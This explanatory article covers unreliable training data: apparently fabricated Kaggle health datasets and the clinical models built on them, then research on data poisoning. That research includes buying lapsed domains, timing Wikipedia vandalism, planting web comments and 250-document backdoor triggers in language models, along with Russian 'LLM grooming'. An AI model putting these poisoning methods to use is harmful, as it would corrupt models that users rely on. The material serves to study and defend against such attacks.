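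The question is reasonable to study because a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time, but studying it properly takes a lot of work. For *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening*, researchers consulted eight specialists on how to record the children, obtained the parents' consent, and filmed each child playing with a caregiver for at least three minutes. This produced 162 usable images of 92 children, about an eighteenth of the number available on Kaggle.

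### Two tables of patients who may not be real

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, was looking for data for his thesis when he noticed that popular health datasets on Kaggle often had no stated source. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*.

The first, the Stroke Prediction Dataset, gives the age, blood glucose, body mass index, smoking status and a few other details of over 5,000 people, and whether each had a stroke. A copy of the same name on another repository lists its source as "Confidential Source" and is restricted to educational use, with a request that researchers who use it credit the author. The second, the Diabetes Prediction Dataset, covers 100,000 people. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an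 Estonian account of a report in *Nature*, the uploader refused to name the source, citing privacy rules.

Gibson and colleagues judged the documentation against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting medical prediction models. The items include where and when the data was collected, who the patients were, and what happened to missing values. Neither dataset met any of the nine. This means that nobody can trace the data, but it doesn't show that somebody made it up. To look for evidence of fabrication, Gibson and colleagues examined the numbers themselves.

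Very few values were missing, although real health data has gaps when patients skip appointments or clinics forget to weigh them. Thousands of records were duplicates. The diabetes table had only 18 different blood glucose readings for 100,000 people. A laboratory that reports glucose in whole milligrams per decilitre has more than 200 possible readings between 80 and 300.

Some of this could have an innocent explanation. An uploader might have deleted incomplete records and rounded the readings, and with so few possible readings, some patients would match by chance. The stroke table also isn't perfectly complete, since it allows "Unknown" as a smoking status. Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a podcast in which a doctor and an AI researcher go through the study, describes a surprisingly weak link between blood glucose and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects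 average glucose over about three months. This is harder to explain, because people with high glucose should usually have high HbA1c too, and rounding should weaken that relationship only a little.

The abstract of the February 2026 preprint called both datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated", as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). The abstract of the version that *BMC Medicine* published in June omits that phrase and concludes that nobody could verify the datasets' authenticity. Both versions recommend against using the datasets for research or patient care.

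The preprint also identified 124 papers that built models on these datasets, while the journal version has 125 studies. ERR Novaator reports 104 models for stroke and 21 for diabetes, a total of 125. At least one paper used both datasets, according to its retraction notice (Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*). The difference is probably due to the preprint counting that paper once and the journal version counting it under each dataset, though the journal version may instead include another paper.

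### From a table to a clinic

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that doctors had used three of the models in practice, and found a fourth use in a medical device patent that cites one of the models. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions of scientific papers, describes some of the papers' claims in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. One model was to be used at a hospital in Indonesia, another had supposedly diagnosed a stroke, and the researchers behind a third said they were deploying it in a local heart clinic. These claims come from the researchers themselves, who may have exaggerated how useful their models were. Gibson and colleagues counted uses and did not measure harm to patients.

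Many more models came with advice to use them. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers contained practical recommendations. Eleven other models had been turned into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public in the summer of 2026.

Some papers named a source for the stroke dataset, although the dataset itself gave none. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, another said that clinical volunteers had provided the data, and another credited health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts can't all be true of the same file. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the study with Gibson, thinks most of these papers were "clearly lying". Such accounts are worse for readers than giving no source, because someone who sees a named clinic has less reason to look for the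 real one.

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the papers, fewer than 6%, according to the researchers' university, QUT (2026). According to the notices from *Scientific Reports*, the editors asked where the data came from and retracted the papers when nobody could say. They did not try to prove that the data was fake. Most of the researchers objected. All five members of one team disagreed with the retraction (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*). In another team, two members agreed and three disagreed (El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*).

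### Popularity as evidence

Before that first retraction, Gibson and Barnett had raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Naeem Ramzan, one of the five, replied by citing 25 other articles that used the same dataset. He wrote that the dataset's continued presence in the literature showed that researchers in the area commonly accepted it.

The trouble is that those 25 articles had no more information about the patients than he did. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any given dataset is fabricated. If ten studies each collect their own data, the chance that all ten rest on fabrications is

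0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

The chance stays at 20% no matter how many studies share one file. Good results are also weak evidence that the patients are real. If a program invented the patients, it invented the test patients by the same rules, and a model can score well by learning those rules.

Review articles make the common origin harder to see. Gibson and colleagues found that 86 reviews cited the models, and Barnett calls the result "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* included ten articles that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records. Reviewers can record which studies reused the same data, as *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* did, so that repeated tests on one dataset are not mistaken for independent confirmation.

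Even criticism can add to a dataset's standing. In July 2026 a preprint justified training on the stroke table because it was "widely adopted" and had been used in more than 100 research articles. That figure came from Barnett and his colleagues, who had counted the articles to warn people against using the dataset. Graham Walker, who runs a company that makes clinical decision tools, described the whole chain on LinkedIn: "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

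### What Kaggle removed, and what it left

In July 2026, Kaggle took down a different stroke dataset, which consisted of photographs of drooping faces, supposedly of 1,024 different patients. Barnett and Gibson found repeated pictures, as well as photographs of children, people with Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke), and several film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the photographs to train a model to detect strokes in real time. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June.

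Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. Kaggle had no rule that a picture labelled "stroke" must show a stroke, though it did prohibit using other people's pictures. Barnett then matched four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained about copyright. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Kaggle removed the dataset after this complaint.

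The tabular Stroke Prediction Dataset was still on Kaggle at the end of July 2026, and removing it would leave copies and derived datasets elsewhere. *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* contains 50,000 artificial records modelled on it and generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its maker labels the records as artificial and deliberately left some values missing so that students can practise handling missing data. If someone reposts the file without the label, readers won't have the clue that made Barnett suspicious, which was a lack of missing values. Elzeki (2026), in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, merged three Kaggle datasets on stroke and heart disease into 143,960 "patient records" with their own permanent identifier. The stroke data may not come from the same table, but the merger adds another step for anyone trying to find out who the patients were.

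### The case for open repositories

Kaggle says that artificial data is legitimate for testing and developing methods, and that nobody should treat these datasets as primary evidence for medical decisions. This is a fair defence of artificial data in general, since a student can learn to fit a model without real patients' records, and using invented ones puts nobody's privacy at risk. But it depends on people knowing which data is artificial, and the uploaders of these two tables had described confidential sources and privacy rules. When Gibson reported the problem, a Kaggle representative told him that the company was working on ways to make artificial data more visible.

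M. Karpagam, whose paper had used both tables, similarly told *Nature* that developers often test their methods on public data and that the team had not meant to draw clinical conclusions. This defence is weaker if the patients are invented, because the method that scores best may only be the best at recovering the formula used to generate the data. Tests on MNIST still ranked methods correctly despite the dataset's faults because its digits were real handwriting. Researchers can at least disclose that they don't know whether their data are real. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 records may be real, partly artificial or wholly artificial, and uses them only as a benchmark.

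Restricting access to medical data would also have a downside. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, told Dominy that DermAtlas, an open collection of skin conditions, is extremely helpful in diagnosing some very rare cases. A single hospital may never see enough such cases to build its own collection.

Data can be open and still have a known origin. In *Data from*, Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi (2026) published records from an urban public health system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which anyone can download. They state that their training and internal test data came from 40,631 patients seen between 2015 and 2017, and they supply both the original files and versions with the missing values filled in. Access to MIMIC-IV is more restricted. *i2b2-ML* describes it as holding the records of 364,627 patients of a named Boston hospital, free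 to researchers who obtain credentials and sign an agreement. The same paper also used a small Kaggle dataset about diabetes in Pima Indian women, so being on Kaggle doesn't by itself mean that a dataset's patients are unknown.

Nobody yet knows how many of Kaggle's health datasets are like the two tables, because Gibson and Barnett picked those two for being popular and looking wrong. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more datasets to find out whether the two are unusual. If the team chooses the 100 at random, its estimate of the share with no traceable origin should be within about ten percentage points of the true figure.

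## Experiments on planting false content in training data

Nobody has shown that the people who uploaded the Kaggle tables meant to mislead anyone, whereas data poisoning is always deliberate. Hundreds of papers have studied the effects of poisoned data, but they usually assume that the attacker can already edit the dataset. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could add anything to a dataset at all.

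### Links that lead somewhere new

A link in a link-list dataset may no longer lead to the picture the curator saw, though people who download the dataset assume it does. Website owners rent their domain names, and when one stops paying, a stranger can take over the name and choose what every old link to it delivers. The dataset still pairs each link with its original caption, so the stranger's picture gets a caption written for a different picture.

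In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for lapsed domains. Three contain faces labelled with people's names, and the other seven pair pictures with captions.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on lapsed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
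| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% |

The oldest datasets are the most vulnerable because more of their domains have had time to expire. But 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M were already on expired domains when it was released, after its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links. Anyone could have bought those domains for under $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second.

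The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six lapsed domains for each one, answered every request with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. Then they altered pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. With 1,000 altered pictures, or about one in 400,000, they could make the model misclassify a picture of their choice 60% of the time. In a second test, they made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

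Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed too. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 180 million pictures had changed in some way by August 2022, so they could only sample a few thousand domains, none of which looked malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack on those two datasets up to that date, though a small one could have escaped the sample.

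### Vandalism that outlives its repair

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots that developers train on can preserve it. Wikipedia releases these snapshots twice a month, and articles were copied in a predictable order, so a vandal could have timed an edit to appear just before an article was copied.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They based the estimate on the public record of past edits and made no edits themselves. They doubt that anyone could poison that many articles in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But even a small fraction of that number would be more than earlier poisoning experiments needed.

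The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were easier targets than English. Developers also depend more on Wikipedia in languages that have little other text online. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, its 2018 language model, only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

### Hashes and waiting periods

A curator can protect a link-list dataset by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. The user's software computes the hash of each download and discards any that don't match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers began publishing hashes for six of the ten datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four from LAION. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

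A hash helps only if someone checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them. Three link-list datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

Honest website owners also change their pictures, for example by resizing them, and this changes the hash. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A user who kept only the matching pictures would discard 1.8 million, nearly all presumably harmless, to exclude an attack that may never have happened. Looser hashes can still match a resized picture, but an attacker can design a picture to pass them.

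For Wikipedia, one remedy is to copy the articles in random order over a whole day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the chance that a badly timed edit misses the copying is about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Another remedy is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply any repairs that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that reaches the released snapshot would fall from about half to a tenth. Neither remedy works against a false statement that editors believe. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

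Common Crawl is harder to protect because legitimate web pages change all the time and no trusted version exists to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might trust a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let strangers comment, so an attacker can put text on them without controlling them. Graf and colleagues estimated in July 2026 how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They took copies of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl, replaced the comments with test text, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. They posted nothing on real sites.

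They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the test comments. Of the pages that reached each filter, the general rules passed 28.8%, the language filter 40.4% and the quality filter 47.1%, which comes to 5.5% for all three. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training set is therefore

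0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That is a share of the filtered dataset, whereas the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters discard. Pages with comments would make up a larger share of the pages that remain. However, the estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the planted text, although many sites block automated posts. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than Dolma 3's.

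The filters score whole pages, so a comment of under 40 words hardly changes the score of a long article. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering, or compare crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

Buying advertisements failed completely as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page's code before the advertisements load, so the saved copy has empty slots where they would be.

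Planting text in a dataset only works if training on it changes the model's output. Graf and colleagues tested this by training small models on web text plus passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, compared with a model of the same size trained without the passages. They measured this again after instruction tuning, a later stage in which the model learns to answer requests from example conversations. The table gives the increase in percentage points when the passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

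| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%, although the tuning data was ordinary chat and safety training, not designed to correct claims about the companies' merits. This is encouraging if the trend continues, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The dose was also high, because a comment is a small part of a page and comments on 0.13% of pages would supply a much smaller share of the tokens.

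At a hundredth of that dose, or 0.001% of the training text, the effect after pretraining grew with model size, from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, probably because the larger models were trained on more planted text. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so the planted text came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. A percentage may therefore be the wrong way to measure the dose.

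### Why more data doesn't dilute the poison

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, larger training sets are harder to attack. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A larger model trained on more text would require more documents.

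Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for at least one kind of attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the rest, all of the two smallest sizes, got half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

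Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that is

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. An attacker can therefore ignore the size of the dataset, and a developer who enlarges it by crawling more websites gives the attacker more places to put 250 documents.

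Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text. The clean text also doesn't contain the trigger phrase. Correct labels can outweigh random wrong ones, but a billion more pages on other subjects add no competing examples of a phrase that occurs only in the planted documents.

If that is right, planted text should do worse where a model has plenty of good evidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found this pattern in small image classifiers. They tried to make models mistake particular photographs of planes for something else, and succeeded 79% of the time on average. Success varied widely, with the attack working every time in 59% of cases but less than 40% of the time in 17%. The photographs that unpoisoned models recognised most reliably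 were generally the hardest to attack. The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the model's design, and could alter 1% of the examples, so real attackers would probably do worse.

The figure of 250 documents is thus a poor guide to how much text it would take to change a model's account of a famous event. Souly and colleagues did not test false claims, but they got similar results with two other triggered behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. They planted examples of the second behaviour in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use after pretraining. There too, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of harmless examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. More complicated behaviours may need more examples.

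The researchers did not put the models that produced gibberish through the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so they don't know whether the gibberish would have survived it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. Earlier studies of persistence reached different conclusions. Graf and colleagues saw a planted behavior fade, but it was a mild preference, which may be easier to erase than a response to a rare phrase. The experiments also used at most 260 billion training tokens, while Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 65 times as many.

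Graf and colleagues combine the two results. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set would take attempts on about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

They consider this feasible for someone with automated software. But the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, while Graf's test comments were about 50 tokens long. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

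Developers have good reason to keep such material out, because they may not be able to remove its effects later. After years of testing ways to find and remove planted behaviours, Reese and colleagues report that removing one completely without damaging the rest of the model remains an unsolved problem. They also found that detection methods work poorly on large language models, which can respond to far too many possible inputs for anyone to test.

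### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant false content for AI systems is the Pravda ("truth") network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited the network's influence in Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to the report, which the AI Incident Database reprints, the network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and grew to about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. A French government agency traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

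The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the sites were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

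Some Russian propagandists have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman relays a Bloomberg report on leaked plans by another operation, the Social Design Agency. The plans included reference websites designed for developers' programs to copy into AI datasets. These statements and plans are evidence of intent but don't show that any of it worked, and propagandists have an interest in exaggerating their success to the people who pay them.

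NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, the testers asked each chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question meant to make it produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. When the testers asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, which had never happened.

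A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, and found much less. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for random variation. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another 30 or so cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim, usually with a warning that it was unverified, although a third of these presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

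Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted refutations separately. But it did classify an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with just a word of caution.

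The two studies' results are closer on a simpler measure, how often a chatbot linked to a Pravda site at all. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues in 34 of 416 (8%). In 2026, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found them in 2 of 30, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. These figures are not estimates of what ordinary users see, because the testers asked about subjects where they expected problems.

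Alyukov and colleagues argue that the links to Pravda sites result from "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers reason that if grooming worked, the links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

That reasoning is doubtful, because planted text should work best where little else competes with it, so successful grooming and a data void would look much the same from outside. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, writes that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues make a better argument from the network's behaviour. It translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that the mainstream press covers heavily,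 and shows no sign of seeking out topics with little coverage. They acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

### Found by search or learned in training

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The model reads the few pages the search returns along with the question, and its parameters don't change. If a page contains false content, the problem ends when the page disappears or the company blocks the site. But content a model learned in training stays in its parameters after the page is gone, and the model can repeat it without naming a source.

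Most of the evidence about the Pravda network concerns what chatbots retrieve through search. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot's source for a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump was a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. A model could hardly have been trained on that article and released in so short a time. Sadeghi and Blachez write of the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although their headline says it has "infected" the tools.

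Newer studies also point to search as a way for false content to reach chatbots. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. Demos was concerned with false material that chatbots find on respectable-looking sites.

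The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots in the European Union give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. This figure is very rough. The project multiplied each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, treated the result as a number of monthly visits, and then used Google searches to guess how many of those visits concerned Ukraine.

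The network could also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources. Developers who block every Pravda domain would still train on those Wikipedia articles. Nobody has measured how much of this text has ended up in models or whether it changed any of them.

The best evidence that propaganda affects models through training comes from ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that a large training set derived from Common Crawl contained news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. When they pretrained an openly available model further on such material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions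 more positively when asked in Chinese than in English.

The last result could have other causes, since Chinese and English writing about China differ in many ways. The extra pretraining is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the model saw, but it shows only how state media can affect a model, not how much it affected the commercial ones. Waight and colleagues ran their audits in 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up on newer models, co-author Messing gave each model half of a phrase typical of state media and found that the newer ones completed it considerably more often. This suggests that the models had trained on text containing these phrases, but doesn't show that their answers favor the views expressed in it.

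This need not be deliberate poisoning, because states can also influence language models unintentionally, as Brandon Stewart, another co-author, says in Princeton SPIA's account of the study (2026). When a government fills its country's newspapers with approved articles for its own citizens, those articles also end up on the web pages that developers later collect.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the share of state media in the FineWeb datasets. They counted both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, compared with 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages came from government-controlled outlets.

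In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers that now block crawlers, while most controlled outlets still allow them. Part of the increase comes from a change in classification, because the monitoring project they relied on moved Voice of America's parent agency to the controlled group in 2025. Under the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Publishers have good reasons to refuse AI companies their work, but when they do, propaganda makes up more of the text that crawlers collect.

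Developers can block known propaganda sites, but this misses a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM* (2026), trained readers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of domains missed most of the pages that supported such a narrative, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the pages did better, but the weaker ones often mistook pages that only discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it.

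The Latvian company Tilde went further when it built a language model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they blocked domains linked to propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Like the word list Google used for C4, this method deletes by subject, so it also removes honest Russian histories of the war.

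## How much of Common Crawl is now written by AI

Common Crawl also collects a great deal of machine-written text that nobody meant as propaganda. A plumber might ask a chatbot for ten articles about blocked drains to attract customers, and the crawler saves them along with pages that people wrote. Authors rarely say whether they used a chatbot, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote or edited it.

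Four research groups published estimates in 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) took 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, instead of Common Crawl.

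| Study | Population | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025 | about 35% |
| He and colleagues | sites new to their Common Crawl sample in January–July 2026 | at least 20.9% |
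| Visokay and colleagues | pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 23.6% |

### New pages and old pages

Both 35% figures are for recent text. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many pages in a 2026 crawl are older than that, so the AI-written share of the whole crawl is much lower than the share of new pages.

The match between the two 35% figures is partly luck. Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10–15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample. Dolezal and colleagues dated each page by when the Internet Archive first saved it. They took one page per website, so a one-person blog counted as much as a national newspaper, and they judged only the longest paragraph on each page.

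Graphite, a company whose figures Visokay and colleagues cite, found that nearly half of English articles were mainly AI-generated, and that the share among new articles barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026. The share of the whole web can still rise. In an invented example, a crawl has 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-written, and each year 200 new pages, half of them AI-written, replace 200 random old ones. After one year, 80 of the original AI-written pages remain and there are 100 new ones, so the share is 18%. After two years it is 24%, and it keeps rising towards half.

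In this example, growth slows from 8 points in the first year to about 6 in the second. Visokay and colleagues found that growth on the real web sped up, with the AI-written share rising by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite counted only articles, so the extra growth may have come from other kinds of pages, or from owners who rewrote old pages.

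### Why 10% and 24% can both come from Common Crawl

The Pew figure and the 24% figure are harder to reconcile because both describe entire crawls made a month apart, and both groups used the same free detector, Open Pangram, from the company Pangram.

Language does not explain the gap. Pew looked only at English pages, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written text is more common in English, at 32.8% of English-only pages compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The two estimates for English alone are therefore 10% and 33%.

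Weighting explains little of the difference either. Pew gave every English page in a crawl the same chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues took extra pages from the most heavily linked domains, which are so few that a random sample would include almost none of them, then weighted the results so that each group of pages counted in proportion to its share of the crawl. Their weighted results therefore describe the average page, as Pew's do.

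The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. Only 58% of the pages in the archive were long enough. If that holds for English pages, and if the short ones contain no AI-written text, the share of all English pages is

0.328 × 0.58 ≈ 0.19

Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13–19% of all English pages if they had kept short pages and menus, which is still above 10%. They and Pew also set different thresholds for how strong the signs of AI had to be, and Pew chose its threshold to match the results of Pangram's paid detector.

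Finally, Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected that share for the detector's mistakes.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector can miss AI-written pages and can flag pages that people wrote. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it leaves alone. If both are known, a standard formula recovers the true share:

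true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 pages, 200 are AI-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 140 of the 200 AI-written pages and 40 of the 800 others, so 180 pages in all, or 18%. The formula gives

(0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20

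The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, but they don't always. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages were AI-written, the same detector would flag 14 of them and 49 of the other 980. The uncorrected figure would be 6.3%, about three times the true share of 2%. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above.

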